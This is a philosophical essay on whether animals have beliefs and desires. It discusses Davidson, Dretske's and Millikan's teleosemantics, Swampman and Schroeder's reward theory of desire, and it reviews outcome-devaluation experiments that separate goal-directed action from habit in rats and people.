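Place's son, Thomas Place, writes in *Understanding the Types of Language in Behavioural Science* (2022) that on the quotational account only skilled users of a language have beliefs, desires and intentions, although animals can share our fears and frustrations, look for things and pay attention. He was replying to Reed (2022), who in *The concept of intensionality in the work of Ullin T. Place* reads the elder Place as having in the end treated opacity as a mark of everyday conversation in general. The son's reading fits his father's 1999 note.

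On this theory, the contrast between content and contingencies applies only to speakers, because a dog's behaviour gives us no opaque clause to compare with a description of its training. But the theory relies too heavily on one sign of belief. Place regarded a belief as a disposition, and a disposition can show itself in several ways. Someone who thinks that the cat is up the oak will say so if we ask, and will also run to the oak, look up and be startled to see the cat in the maple. The dog does all of this except speak. It seems arbitrary to count only speech, particularly as we naturally think that a person says the cat is up the oak because she believes it.

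### A dilemma for linguistic criteria

In *About aboutness*, Burgos (2007) raises a more general problem for anyone who defines intentionality by the opacity of sentences, as he thinks Foxall does. We must either restrict intentionality to human beings or talk of a mental language. Place accepted the restriction, at least for beliefs, but psychologists who study animal cognition can't. Behaviour analysts can't accept a mental language, though Fodor welcomed it.

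The dilemma arises only if the sentences have to belong to the creature we are describing, but the sentences we test for opacity are our own. We can give an opaque report of the dog that knows someone by smell and by sight without connecting the two, even if the dog has no inner word for either. Opacity in our sentences can therefore be evidence of how an animal distinguishes things without being what makes its states about anything. This is one way to follow Burgos's own advice to abandon the linguistic view of intentionality.

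### Davidson's case against the dog

Davidson accepted that the dog behaves as if it thinks the cat is up the oak, but denied that it thinks so. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three arguments for this denial in his work.

The argument from opacity is that we can't justify one description of the dog's thought over countless others. Does the dog think that the cat is in the tree, or that the small furry object is in the tallest thing in the yard? Davidson saw no way to decide without speech. Several philosophers, including David Armstrong and José Bermúdez, reply that we can study which differences the animal responds to, and stipulate that our words mean only what is needed to capture those differences. Armstrong adds that we usually intend only to say which cat and tree the dog's belief is about, and leave open how the dog thinks of them.

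Davidson argues from holism that even this is too strong. He holds that nobody can have a belief about a cat without many other beliefs about cats, such as that they are solid, last through changes and move about by themselves. Otherwise nothing would make the belief about a cat rather than about a cat's surface or appearance. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore object that if beliefs depended on each other so closely, no two people would ever believe the same thing, since no two people share all their background beliefs. A milder and more plausible requirement would be that the dog at least expects the cat to go on existing when leaves hide it. A dog that keeps barking up the tree after losing sight of the cat gives some sign of this expectation.

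His main argument doesn't depend on the choice of description:

1. A creature has beliefs only if it has the concept of belief.
2. A creature has the concept of belief only if it has language.
3. So a creature without language has no beliefs.

Davidson supported the first premise by appealing to surprise. If you believe there is a coin in your pocket and find none, you are surprised, and he thought being surprised involves realising that your earlier belief was false. For the second premise, he argued that a creature can grasp the difference between what it believes and what is true only by comparing its beliefs with those of others, and that this comparison requires language.

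Peter Carruthers offers a simpler account of surprise. A mechanism could detect a conflict between "there is a coin in my pocket" and "there is no coin in my pocket" and respond by raising alertness, widening the eyes and directing attention to the pocket. It would have to register what the creature believes, but wouldn't need to represent it as a belief, so we can't infer from a creature's surprise that it has the concept of belief. Robert Lurz questions Davidson's second premise. People constantly ascribe beliefs to dogs based on their behaviour. Even if such ascriptions are never justified, they are possible, so Davidson needs a further reason to think that one animal couldn't make them about another.

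Roskies (2015), in *Davidson on Believers*, argues that the two premises are plausible only if "the concept of belief" means something different in each. If it means a full understanding that people can hold false beliefs, the first premise seems false, because toddlers seem to have beliefs before they have that understanding. If it means only some sense that the world is independent of how it appears, the first premise is more plausible, but the second loses its support. Using a different meaning in each premise makes the argument invalid.

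She also finds no good reason for Davidson to treat speech as the only adequate evidence of belief. He held that we ascribe beliefs to people by finding the interpretation that makes best sense of what they do, and he wouldn't have denied beliefs to a person who stays silent. Even if speech were the best evidence, it wouldn't be the only evidence, just as a rash can be a sign of Lyme disease although some patients never get one. His arguments show at most that speech helps us ascribe beliefs more precisely. If he had been right, reinforcement contingencies would have been the only candidate explanation of what the dog does.

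### Wanting water

All four accounts of the that-clause start from belief. Desire fits them less easily, because "the hiker wants water" and "the rat wants food" have no that-clause. To get one, we have to expand the first into something like "the hiker wants it to be the case that she drinks water".

There is a good case for adding the clause. If someone empties a bucket over the hiker's head, she gets water but not what she wanted, and adding the clause lets us say why. Time expressions also suggest a missing verb. In "She wants water by noon", "by noon" must date her getting or drinking the water, since she wants it already. Finally, desires have to connect with beliefs. What the rat wants when it presses the lever should match what it believes pressing will bring about, and this match is easy to state if both are propositions.

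"That I drink water" isn't quite right either. It would be true even if the hiker drank seawater, or if she first drank something next week. We can add that the water must be fresh and come soon, but nothing in a thirsty animal seems to determine where we should stop adding conditions. The word "I" is also a problem, because a thirsty rat goes to the water bottle, and we have no reason to think that it must first represent itself as one of the things in the world. Other attitudes don't have propositions as their objects at all. A man who loves his daughter may want many things to be true of her, but the object of his love is his daughter.

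The example of love shows that some attitudes have objects instead of propositions, but not that desire does. Place suggested how it could. A description such as "a pen" can indicate the range of things that would end a search or satisfy a desire. "She wants a pen" means that any pen will do, while "she wants her pen" means that only one will. This gives a desire conditions of satisfaction without a that-clause, and the account also applies to animals that couldn't ask for anything.

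Place limited this account, however. He thought that when an explanation combines what someone wants with what they believe, we have to interpret both as quotations. On this view, we could say that a dog wants the stick, but not that it wants the stick and believes that its master has hidden the stick behind his back. The limit is hard to defend, because a dog that runs round behind its master gives as much evidence of the belief as of the desire.

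The choice between objects and propositions may matter less than it seems. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if I want a mosquito to buzz off, my desire is directed at both the mosquito and the possibility that it leaves. We can likewise say that the hiker's desire is for water and use a clause to say when it would be satisfied. The clause would then belong to our theory of her desire, and she could have the desire without thinking in clauses.

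If "wants food" is complete as it stands, grammar no longer separates desire from reinforcement, since "Food reinforces pressing" uses the same noun. The two still differ without a that-clause, because a rat can want food that never arrives, but food has to arrive to reinforce anything.

### Maps in place of sentences

Beliefs might not have the form of sentences, even when we need sentences to ascribe them. Frank Ramsey compared a belief to a map by which we steer. A map can be accurate or inaccurate, and someone can use it to get what they want, but it has no subject or verb. Maps fall somewhere between pictures and statements, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the relation between pictorial content and the content of thoughts and statements as an open question.

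Suppose the dog has something like a map of the garden. When it learns that the cat is in the maple, it moves one marker, which also updates the cat's distance from the oak, the fence and the house. A creature with a list of sentences would have to revise the sentence about each distance separately or infer the new distances. If the dog has such a map, it is also a mistake to ask how many beliefs it has about the garden, because we can read any number of true that-clauses off one map without finding a separate part of it for each.

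Maps can also reproduce two features that seemed to favour inner sentences. If a map has movable markers for the dog and the cat, a creature that can represent the dog to the left of the cat can also represent the cat to the left of the dog. And Ava's map of the sky could have two markers for Venus, one representing it as shining and the other as out of view. So neither families of related thoughts nor opaque ascriptions prove that thinkers have a language in their heads.

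Maps are worse at representing what isn't so and what might be. It is hard to draw a map showing that the cat is in either the oak or the maple but not both, or that there are no cats anywhere. People believe such things all the time, which is some reason to think that at least human beliefs are not all like maps.

The rat's supposed belief is also hard to put on a map, because "pressing brings food" isn't about where anything is. An ordinary map of the chamber would show the lever and the food tray but not what happens when the rat presses. We would have to add an arrow from pressing to food that applies only while the light is on. The result would be closer to a flow chart than to a map, but it would still need no sentences, and it could still be wrong, as it would have been on the morning the dispenser jammed.

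## How could reinforcement produce states with content?

Several philosophers have argued that a history of reinforcement can give an animal states that are true or false, even though the rewards themselves, such as a rat's food pellets, are neither. Their theories also try to explain how a belief can be mistaken, which the comparison with temperature left unexplained.

The simplest causal theory, on which a mental state represents whatever causes it, can't explain mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing along a street and takes it for a cat. Cats usually cause the state she is in, but this time paper caused it. On the simple theory, her state therefore represents "a cat or crumpled paper", which makes it correct. We could say instead that the state represents a cat only when a cat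 causes it, but then it doesn't represent a cat this time, so she still hasn't made a mistake. A theory of content has to distinguish false representations from states that aren't representations at all, a distinction Millikan (1991) draws in *Compare and Contrast Dretske, Fodor, and Millikan on Teleosemantics*.

Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske both derive content from functions, an approach philosophers call teleosemantics. On this view, a thing's function is whatever natural selection or a similar process favoured it for, so it can have a function that it can't perform. A failing heart, for example, still has the function of pumping blood, because animals have hearts as a result of earlier hearts pumping blood. Reinforcement is a similar process, since within one animal's life it preserves some responses and not others because of their consequences.

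### Dretske's rat

Dretske set out his account in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), and Stich (1990) works through it in *Building Belief* using the example of a rat, a light and a bar. Let $F$ be the light being on, $C$ the state that the light produces in the rat's visual system, and $M$ the rat pressing the bar.

Before any training, $C$ already indicates that the light is on. Dretske's notion of indication is strict. $C$ indicates $F$ only if $F$ obtains and, given certain background conditions,

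$$P(F \mid C) = 1$$

Indication can depend on a local regularity rather than a law of nature. In Dretske's neighbourhood, a ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door, but it would stop doing so if squirrels began pressing the buttons. Indication is not yet representation, because nothing can indicate what isn't so. If $C$ occurs while the light is off, it does not indicate that the light is on.

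At this stage $C$ does not lead to pressing. During training, presses that accompany $C$ bring pellets and other presses don't, so $C$ comes to cause $M$. Dretske's central claim is that $C$ gains control of pressing *because* it indicates the light. Pressing during a state that came and went regardless of the light would have brought pellets no more often than pressing at any other time.

Once reinforcement has recruited $C$ to cause pressing, $C$ has the function of indicating that the light is on. Suppose that sunlight reflecting off the lamp puts the rat in state $C$ while the light is off. $C$ doesn't indicate that the light is on in this case, but it still has that function, so it misrepresents the light as being on. Because $C$ also guides what the rat does, it counts on this account as a belief, or at least as what Stich calls a "proto-belief". The pellets don't represent anything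 and matter only because they connected $C$ to pressing.

Dretske also wanted the content of $C$ to help explain the press. This is difficult because a physiologist could trace the electrical and chemical events from $C$ to the rat's paw without asking what $C$ represents. In a 1990 passage quoted in *It Is What You Think*, Dretske worried that the fact that certain states are beliefs and desires might be as irrelevant to what they cause as a brick's origin in Hoboken is to its breaking a window.

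He answered by distinguishing triggering causes from structuring causes. A triggering cause sets off an effect, and a structuring cause is why the trigger has that effect. In the computer example from *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004), moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, but the hardware and the program are why moving the mouse does this. Similarly, the light triggers the rat's press today, but the earlier training is why the light has this effect. We can explain why the rat's paw went down just now by mentioning the light and the nerves, but to explain why $C$ makes this rat press instead of groom itself, we have to mention what $C$ indicated during training.

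This does not obviously give content a causal role. $C$ acquired its content only when training connected it to pressing, so the connection must have come from the earlier correlation between $C$ and the light, not from the content. Dretske could reply that ascribing the content means saying that training recruited $C$ because it indicated the light, so the ascription cites the right cause. The reply is fair, but it makes "the rat pressed because it believed the light was on" the same kind of explanation as "the man sets nets because he has caught fish with them before". Dretske adds an inner state that can occur in error, as when $C$ occurs with the light off.

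Under the strict definition of indication, if $C$ ever occurs without the light during training, it doesn't indicate the light and so can't be recruited for doing so. Stich adds that it may be unclear what a state indicates. Birds learn to avoid monarch butterflies, which taste foul. Viceroys look just like monarchs but, in this example, taste fine. The bird's state indicates a monarch where there are no viceroys, but only a monarch or a viceroy where both are common. Suppose viceroys gradually become rarer from one end of a region to the other. A bird in the middle that avoids a viceroy may have mistaken it for a monarch, or correctly represented it as "a monarch or a viceroy". Stich sees no principled way to decide.

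### Millikan's alternative

Millikan begins with one system that produces a representation and another that uses it, which natural selection or learning has adapted to each other. Beavers, for example, splash their tails on the water to warn other beavers, which then dive for cover. Diving helps them if there is danger and wastes energy if there isn't. The splash therefore represents danger at that place and time. It doesn't have to correlate perfectly with danger, and most splashes may even be false alarms. Millikan calls the presence of danger a "Normal" condition for using the splash. She capitalises the word to mean what was the case on the occasions that explain why beavers still respond this way, rather than what usually happens.

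Some representations also vary systematically with what they represent. A honeybee's waggle dance includes a run whose direction and length guide the flight of the bees that watch it. We can write the rule that connects dances with their contents as

$$(\theta, \ell) \mapsto \text{nectar in direction } r(\theta) \text{ at distance } d(\ell)$$

where $\theta$ is the direction of the run and $\ell$ its length. A particular dance is true if there is nectar at the place the rule assigns to it.

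The rat's visual system produces $C$, and the system that controls pressing uses it. The presses that brought food established this use, so on Millikan's theory $C$ should represent that pressing will now bring food. $C$ might also be directive, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that she allows for "pushmi-pullyu" representations, which both describe a situation and direct a response.

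As long as the apparatus works, the light is on exactly when pressing will bring food, so the two theories agree about when $C$ is correct. They disagree when something goes wrong:

| What happens while the rat is in state $C$ | "The light is on" (Dretske) | "Pressing will bring food" (Millikan) |
|---|---|---|
| Light on, dispenser working | True | True |
| Light on, dispenser jammed | True | False |
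| Sun on the lamp, dispenser switched on by hand | False | True |
| Sun on the lamp, dispenser off | False | False |

On the morning of the jam, an onlooker would say that the rat had a false belief, which fits Millikan's theory. But if $C$ represents only that the light is on, it was correct that morning, and Dretske would need to find the false belief in some other state that training had produced.

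Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu makes Millikan's sort of content look less attractive. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs in response to red. They enjoy this state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the sunrise or some red flowers. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory the brain state represents fewer snorf in that direction, not red, because only the absence of snorf explains why the mutation spread. Yet a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and it will eagerly join a crowd of snorf if someone plants a red flag in the middle.

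Millikan accepts this result. She replies that we have to distinguish the properties an animal represents from those that cause it to represent them. Otherwise a tortoise couldn't represent something as food, since nobody can see that a thing is nutritious. This is a good point about the tortoise, but it's hard to believe that the kimu are thinking about snorf. The rat is an easier case for Millikan, because a pellet strengthens the rat's pressing only if it affects the rat, whereas the absence of snorf never had to affect any kimu's senses.

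### Food, pellet or small brown object

Even if $C$ correlates perfectly with the light, it indicates much more. In Stich's version of the chamber, the experimenter closes a switch that turns on the light and also closes a second switch, which connects the bar to the dispenser. $C$ therefore indicates that both switches are closed, that the experimenter is in the laboratory and that the city has electric power. It also indicates that pressing the bar will produce a piece of Rat Chow, and that it will produce food. Stich is willing to dismiss the city's power supply, but he sees no way to choose among several of the other conditions.

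Millikan's theory seems to leave a similar choice, because each pellet that followed a press was food, a pellet and a small brown object. The rat's history therefore fits both an expectation of food and an expectation of a small brown object. If the experimenter then fills the dispenser with brown beads, only the second expectation is correct, and if he fills it with cheese, only the first is.

We can rule out some of these contents because selection depends on causes. Hearts thump as well as pump blood, but only the pumping kept our ancestors alive, so only pumping is the heart's function. Likewise, if the colour of the pellets did nothing to strengthen pressing, "brown" is not part of what the training selected for. We could check this by using green pellets, much as Reynolds separated colour from shape for his pigeons.

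The remaining content may still not be "food". Rats will also press for saccharin, which tastes sweet but doesn't nourish them, so taste is at least part of what strengthens pressing. The nutritional value of sweet things helps to explain why natural selection gave rats a liking for them. We may have to settle for "something sweet" as the content unless we consider the rat's ancestors as well as its training, which would allow us to call it "food".

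It is also hard to know which link in a chain of causes a state represents. Dretske raised this problem in 1986 with bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets guide them down towards sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive, but someone holding a bar magnet can lead them up to their deaths. In that case, the bacteria's magnets misrepresent their surroundings if their function is to indicate where there is less oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Both descriptions of the function seem right, because the magnets help the bacteria find sediment with little oxygen by following the field.

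Dretske proposed that learning removes the ambiguity. Suppose the rat learns that a tone also signals food, and later that a vibration in the floor does. If the same inner state now controls pressing in all these cases, it indicates something the signals have in common, such as that pressing will bring food, and no longer indicates the light. We can't reduce this to "light or tone or vibration", since the rat can always learn another signal. Barry Loewer objected that the list will be complete when the rat dies. Dretske could reply that the content depends on which signals the rat could have learned, but then its actual history no longer fixes the content by itself. His proposal also brings him closer to Millikan, because a rat with several signals for food has a state about food.

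Karen Neander ties content more closely to what the senses can detect. A frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving. Its visual system has never been sensitive to nutritional value, so natural selection can't have favoured the system for responding to it. In her view the frog's state represents something small, dark and moving, whereas for Millikan it represents frog food. Neander excludes the light reaching the frog's eye from the content because the visual system responds to the light as a means of responding to the object, not the reverse. Her account gives a fairly definite answer and suits scientists who study vision. But it implies that a frog makes no visual mistake when it snaps at a small, dark, moving thing it can't eat.

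Another option is to accept that some contents are indeterminate. Bergman defends this view by comparing indeterminacy to vagueness, and argues that it need not spread to propositional attitudes such as people's beliefs. Accepting indeterminacy seems right for the frog and perhaps for the rat, where choosing between two contents may be like choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

None of these replies yields content as fine-grained as a that-clause expresses. Jerry Fodor argued that neither selection nor an experiment on a pigeon can distinguish properties that always go together, such as a figure's having three sides and its having three angles. Defenders of teleosemantics answer that selection can distinguish two properties if they have different effects. If they don't, they may be a single property that we represent in two ways. This answers the objection, but it concedes that the difference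 lies in how we represent the property. Ava's two beliefs about Venus raise the same issue, because a history that connects both of the names she uses to one planet gives both beliefs the same object.

Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, hold that a theory of content must explain how a state can be true or false, but need not explain how it can represent one object in different ways, because Millikan can solve puzzles like Ava's without such differences in content. A less radical option would be to let history determine what Ava's beliefs are about and to explain the rest by how she uses the two names. Either way, reinforcement alone won't provide everything we seem to attribute to Ava when we say that she "believes that Hesperus is shining".

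### A duplicate with no past

If content depends on history, a perfect physical copy of a believer could believe nothing. Davidson imagined in 1987 that a random collision of particles creates such a copy of him, called Swampman. Davidson's friends take Swampman's noises for conversation, but he has never learned anything and has no ancestors. On the theories of Dretske and Millikan, his states have no content when he first appears. Similarly, if a copy of our trained rat appeared in the next chamber, it would press when the light came on, for the same physiological reasons as the original, without representing anything.

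Many people find this hard to believe, at least about Swampman. Millikan and Neander reply that they are trying to discover what content really is, not to analyse how people use the word. A liquid that looks and tastes like water but isn't H₂O is not water, even if everyone thinks it is. Similarly, Swampman could seem to have beliefs without having any. But this reply assumes that having the right history makes a state a belief, just as being H₂O makes a liquid water, and the Swampman example calls that assumption into question.

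Lalor (1998) gives the historical side a better argument in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*. He imagines that he is having a heart attack and that a copy of him appears at that moment, clutching its chest. Lalor's heart is malfunctioning, because it should be pumping. Nothing has ever given the copy's heart the job of pumping, so we have no grounds for saying that it is malfunctioning. If the copy's heart can't malfunction, its brain may not be capable of error either.

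Lalor's own view is more generous. Suppose the copy appears near a swamp with its arm about to shoo away a fly, and there really is a fly, which it follows with its eyes and mutters about. Lalor thinks that by then its states are about the fly, because contact with its surroundings is now helping to sustain them. A similar proposal would be easy to apply to the copied rat because of reinforcement. As soon as a press brings a pellet, the link between the rat's inner state and pressing persists partly because it led to food. But Millikan and Neander would reject this proposal, since they hold that nothing without an evolutionary history can really begin to learn.

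The copied rat also shows that history matters little for prediction, since anyone who knew the state of its brain could predict its first press as well as the original's. History is supposed to add a standard by which the state could be wrong. It's easier to accept that a newly created rat lacks such a standard than that a newly created person, such as Swampman, does. If Swampman sees red, it presumably seems to him that something is red, and this already looks like a state with content.

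### Reward and desire

A state that guides when the rat presses is at most a belief. David Papineau offers a related theory of desire, on which a desire's content is the effect that selection favoured it for producing. A belief's content is then whatever must be true for the resulting action to satisfy the desire. If someone goes to the fridge because she wants food, for example, she believes that there is food in the fridge. The theory has trouble with new desires. Probably nobody has ever wanted to dance around a magnolia tree wearing two carrots for horns, so selection can't have favoured that desire for its effects. Papineau can say that new desires get their content from concepts with a longer history, but he then has to explain why familiar desires don't get theirs in the same way.

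Timothy Schroeder gives reward a different role in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004). People who want something tend to pursue it and to be pleased when they get it, and getting it also changes what they do in future. Schroeder takes this connection with learning to be the essence of desire, whereas many philosophers choose the pursuit or the pleasure. On his theory, to desire that P is to represent that P in a way that tends to drive the reward signal. In mammals this signal depends largely on dopamine, and it alters the connections between brain cells. When the rat tastes a pellet, it represents that it has food, and this representation contributes to the signal, which strengthens whatever led to the press.

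On this view, food reinforces pressing because the rat wants food. This would explain why Skinner could so often write "reinforced by" where Chomsky thought he meant "wants". Schroeder's theory also allows for desires that we can't act on. A football supporter at home can't help her team, but seeing it score still drives the reward signal. The reward signal explains only why the rat wants what it represents, not why its state represents food in the first place. Explaining that requires a theory of content such as Dretske's or Millikan's.

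One objection to Schroeder's theory is that someone could have desires without being able to learn from reward. Imagine an injury destroys a woman's reward system but leaves everything else working. She says she is thirsty, goes to the tap and drinks with relief, but drinking no longer reinforces anything. We would surely say she wanted the water. Schroeder could reply that no human brain works like this. People with Parkinson's disease, who lose many of the cells that produce dopamine, find it hard to start moving, which suggests that the reward system also underlies ordinary motivation. He could then identify desire with that system, as chemists identify water with H₂O. This is a plausible theory of human desire, but it gives us no reason to deny that a creature with a different kind of brain could want water too.

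### Directedness without content

Hutto and Satne (2015) argue in *The natural origins of content* that these theories explain something real but misname it, and that we must give up the assumption that intentionality always involves content. Slors (2015) illustrates their view with a frog in *Two Improvements to the Intentional Stance Theory*. Natural selection has directed the frog's behaviour at flies, and this directedness is a basic kind of intentionality, which Hutto and Satne call "ur-intentionality". But the frog does not represent the fly *as* food, because it has no contrasting concepts that would make "food" informative. As Slors writes, "Succeeding in feeding yourself is not the same thing as getting things right". States that can be true or false arise later, with social and cultural practices.

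If this is right, the rat's press on the morning of the jam failed, but the rat had no false belief. Its training had directed it at food without producing anything that could be true or false.

Slors thinks that ur-intentionality can help Dennett, because it exists whether or not anyone ascribes it. When we say that an animal has beliefs and desires, we would then be relying on a fact about the animal as well as on a useful way of predicting what it does. But Dennett also needs to explain how a dog barking up the wrong tree can be wrong about where the cat is. Ur-intentionality might explain why the dog's behaviour is directed at the cat, but it can't explain the dog's mistake if it can't be true or false.

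Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, who defend ur-intentionality in *Evolving Enactivism*, have also argued that adding a biological function to a correlation does not produce truth. Mann and Pain reply that Millikan doesn't define content as a correlation plus a function. A correlation holds between types, such as bee dances and nectar sites in general, whereas her mapping rule assigns a place to each particular dance, and the bees' success depends on whether there is nectar there. If a dance sends them north when the nectar is to the east, we can say exactly what was wrong with it. It seems too strict to deny that such a dance is incorrect just because no bee has the concept of nectar.

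Hutto and Satne are more convincing when they deny that the frog has anything like our concept of food. But we can accept this without giving up content altogether. *Being Clear on Content* (Coelho Mollo 2015) suggests that there are also contentful states that fall short of beliefs and desires. The rat's state $C$ seems to be one of these. It can occur when pressing won't bring food, and this mismatch explains why the press fails. But a state that merely triggers pressing when the light appears gives us no reason to think that the rat could combine what it has learned about the lever with a change in what it wants.

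## Which experiments tell belief and desire from habit?

Someone who believes the corner shop sells oysters will go there if she likes oysters, but not if oysters made her ill last week. Psychologists have looked for the same flexibility in rats and often found it, though they disagree about what it shows.

Researchers sought such experiments partly because they were dissatisfied with looser standards. Heyes (1987), in *Contrasting Approaches to the Legitimation of Intentional Language within Comparative Psychology*, complained that Dennett and the ethologist Donald Griffin both encouraged talk of animals' beliefs without explaining when to withhold it. Griffin cited caddis fly larvae, which build cases from pieces of leaf in a staggered pattern. If someone trims the front of a finished case to a smooth edge, the larva cuts leaves into new shapes and restores the pattern, which Griffin found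 "suggestive of intentional action". But people also see intentions in filmed triangles and circles that move in the right way, so finding it easy to describe something as intentional is weak evidence that it is.

### Two criteria

In "The Intentionality of Animal Action" (1990), Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed stricter criteria. An animal's action is intentional only if it depends on a belief that the action causes some outcome, and on a desire for that outcome. The two states also have to produce the action rationally, so that their contents make it a sensible thing to do. For an action $R$ and an outcome $O$, the pattern is

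$$\text{desire: access}(O), \quad \text{belief: cause}(R, \text{access}(O)) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{perform } R$$

We can test each criterion with an experiment. To test for the desire, we change how much the animal values the outcome without changing its experience of the action. To test for the belief, we change what the action does and keep the outcome's value the same.

The main rival explanation is habit. On the simplest theory of habit, pellets strengthen a connection between the sight of the lever and pressing, but the connection contains no information about pellets. Dretske's rat, whose state $C$ came to trigger pressing, might have only this connection. A rat with only a habit will keep pressing for a food it now dislikes until the new consequences of pressing weaken the connection.

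### Spoiling the reward

In 1981, Adams and Dickinson reported two outcome devaluation experiments with hungry rats. Each rat earned one kind of food by pressing a lever and received another kind without having to press. The two foods came on separate days in the first experiment and alternated strictly within each session in the second. The experimenters then gave the experimental group an aversion to the food they had earned, and the control group an aversion to the free food, by making the rats ill after they ate it. When the rats could press the lever again, the experimental group pressed less than the control group.

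The free food strengthens the design because rats in both groups had eaten both foods and had been ill, so the difference can't be due to a general loss of appetite or a dislike of the chamber. The design also helps show whether the rat expects food, a pellet or a small brown object. If the rats had connected pressing only with "food", an aversion to either kind should have affected pressing equally. It didn't, so they must have connected pressing with something more specific.

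The lever produced no food during this test. If it had, the experimental rats' first few presses would have brought food that now tasted foul, and they might have pressed less as a result. Thorndike or Skinner could have explained that without mentioning what the rats wanted. But the rats received no food in the test, the two groups had the same history at the lever before it, and illness had never followed a press. The experimental rats seem to have combined two things they had learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is now nasty.

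The empty dispenser is also relevant to Chisholm's marks, because the rats' behaviour depended on the value of pellets that never arrived. If the rats believed that pressing would bring pellets, the belief was false throughout the test.

Experimenters usually add a second test with the reward restored, to check that the aversion took hold. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* describes a typical procedure. On each of three days, the rats received 40 free deliveries of the reward, followed by an injection of either lithium chloride, which makes them ill, or harmless saline. A day after the last injection, they could press the lever for ten minutes without reward, and a day later for fifteen minutes with it. The second test matters most when the first shows no difference between the groups, because the rats might be pressing out of habit or might still like the food.

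### How training makes a habit

Adams (1982) rewarded some rats for 100 presses and others for 500. He then made half the rats in each group ill after eating the pellets, and the other half ill at a different time. Among the rats with 100 rewarded presses, those with an aversion to the pellets pressed less in the unrewarded test. Among the rats with 500, the aversion made no clear difference. So pressing may at first depend on what the rat wants and stop depending on it as training continues, even though the movement and the chamber stay the same.

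Dickinson explained this by what a rat can learn about the relation between its rate of pressing and its rate of reward. A well-practised rat presses steadily, so it has little recent experience of what happens when it presses less. The schedule of reinforcement should matter too. If a rat presses $r$ times a minute and on average every $n$th press pays, it earns food at the rate

$$f_{\text{ratio}} = \frac{r}{n}$$

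and doubling its presses doubles its food. On an interval schedule like the one Reynolds used for his pigeons, if the average wait is $T$ minutes and presses come at random moments, the rate is about

$$f_{\text{interval}} = \frac{1}{T + 1/r}$$

On an interval schedule with a half-minute wait, doubling the rate of pressing from 30 to 60 presses a minute increases the food only from 1.88 to 1.94 pellets a minute. Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams reported in 1983 that devaluation affected rats less after interval training than after ratio training, as this explanation predicts.

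Later results are less consistent. In *Ethanol Seeking by Long Evans Rats Is Not Always a Goal-Directed Behavior*, pairing the reward with illness had no detectable effect on unrewarded pressing in any of three extensively trained groups, even though one had trained on a ratio schedule. The kind of food may also matter. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, rats ate their fill of the reward before the test. Those trained with sugar solution became insensitive to its lower value, while those trained with grain pellets did not, although the two groups had performed alike in training. Each group had only five rats, so the experiment needs repeating.

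*Stimulus control of habits* provides a clearer example of habit. Rats learned to press different levers in response to different signals, with sucrose pellets as the reward. Some of the rats then developed an aversion to the pellets. In an unrewarded test, all the rats still chose the appropriate lever, and those with the aversion pressed about as much as the others. Once pellets were available again, the rats with the aversion pressed much less. They had remembered precisely which lever went with which signal, but their dislike of the pellets didn't affect their pressing until pellets arrived.

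### Habits in people

Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009) found a similar effect of training in people. Their volunteers pressed buttons for snacks on one day or on three, then ate one of the snacks until they wanted no more of it. In a test without snacks, those trained for one day pressed less for that snack, but those trained for three days did not.

Other researchers have had trouble finding the effect. In *Shifting the balance between goals and habits* (2018), de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce habits by extended training, including two attempts to repeat the 2009 result. In a preregistered study across four laboratories, Pool and colleagues (2022) found no overall effect of the amount of training. An exploratory analysis suggested that people low in the emotional component of stress became more habitual with training, while people high in it were habitual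 from the start. This is a hypothesis for another experiment to test.

These failures don't show that people have no habits. A few days in a laboratory are little practice compared with years of driving home by the same route, and volunteers may think about the task in a way that rats don't. Hardwick and colleagues (2019) found habits by limiting the time people had to prepare a response. Their volunteers practised pressing a particular key for each symbol, and the experimenters then changed some of the pairings. People pressed the new keys when they had enough time, but those who had practised for days often pressed the old ones when they had only a fraction of a second to prepare.

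Someone who drives towards her old house after moving doesn't believe that she still lives there. An action that fails the devaluation test may therefore be a habit even though the agent has the relevant belief and desire. The test classifies particular actions, so one habitual action doesn't show that the creature has no beliefs.

### Finding out what a food is worth

A rat can also fail the test because it hasn't discovered that the outcome has changed in value. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, give an example from experiments that Dickinson did with G. R. Dawson. Sugar solution is worth more than dry pellets to a thirsty rat, but rats trained while hungry adjusted their actions when thirsty only if they had previously consumed both foods in that state. An experimenter who saw no change in rats without that experience could wrongly conclude that their behaviour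 wasn't intentional.

Balleine and Dickinson reported in 1991 that illness works in much the same way. Rats that had been ill after eating a food went on pressing a lever for it unless they had tasted it again before the test. When a procedure pairs the food with illness over several days, rats taste it again during the later pairings. Psychologists call this process incentive learning. Similarly, a person who got food poisoning from a dish might order it again a month later and discover at the first mouthful that she can no longer bear it.

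Incentive learning complicates the second criterion, because it is unclear what the ill rat wants before it tastes the food again. The rat works for the food, so on an action-based theory it wants the food, but it wouldn't enjoy the food or keep eating it. The pressing may depend on a stored estimate of how good the food is. Such an estimate can be out of date, so it has the direction of fit of a belief. Devaluation may then work by correcting the rat's belief about the food, and the rat's desire would be a more general one for things that taste good. The experiments don't distinguish this description from the simpler one that the rat stops wanting the food.

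### Making the action useless

The first criterion requires that the action depend on what the animal believes about its effects. An experimenter can test this by giving the rat rewards it hasn't worked for. The usual measure of contingency is

$$\Delta P = P(O \mid R) - P(O \mid \neg R)$$

Suppose a press brings water with a probability of 1 in 20, and water never comes without a press. $\Delta P$ is then 0.05. If the experimenter makes water just as likely in moments without a press, $\Delta P$ falls to 0. Presses still bring water as often as before, but pressing no longer improves the rat's chances of getting it. Hammond (1980) found that thirsty rats press less when free water removes the contingency.

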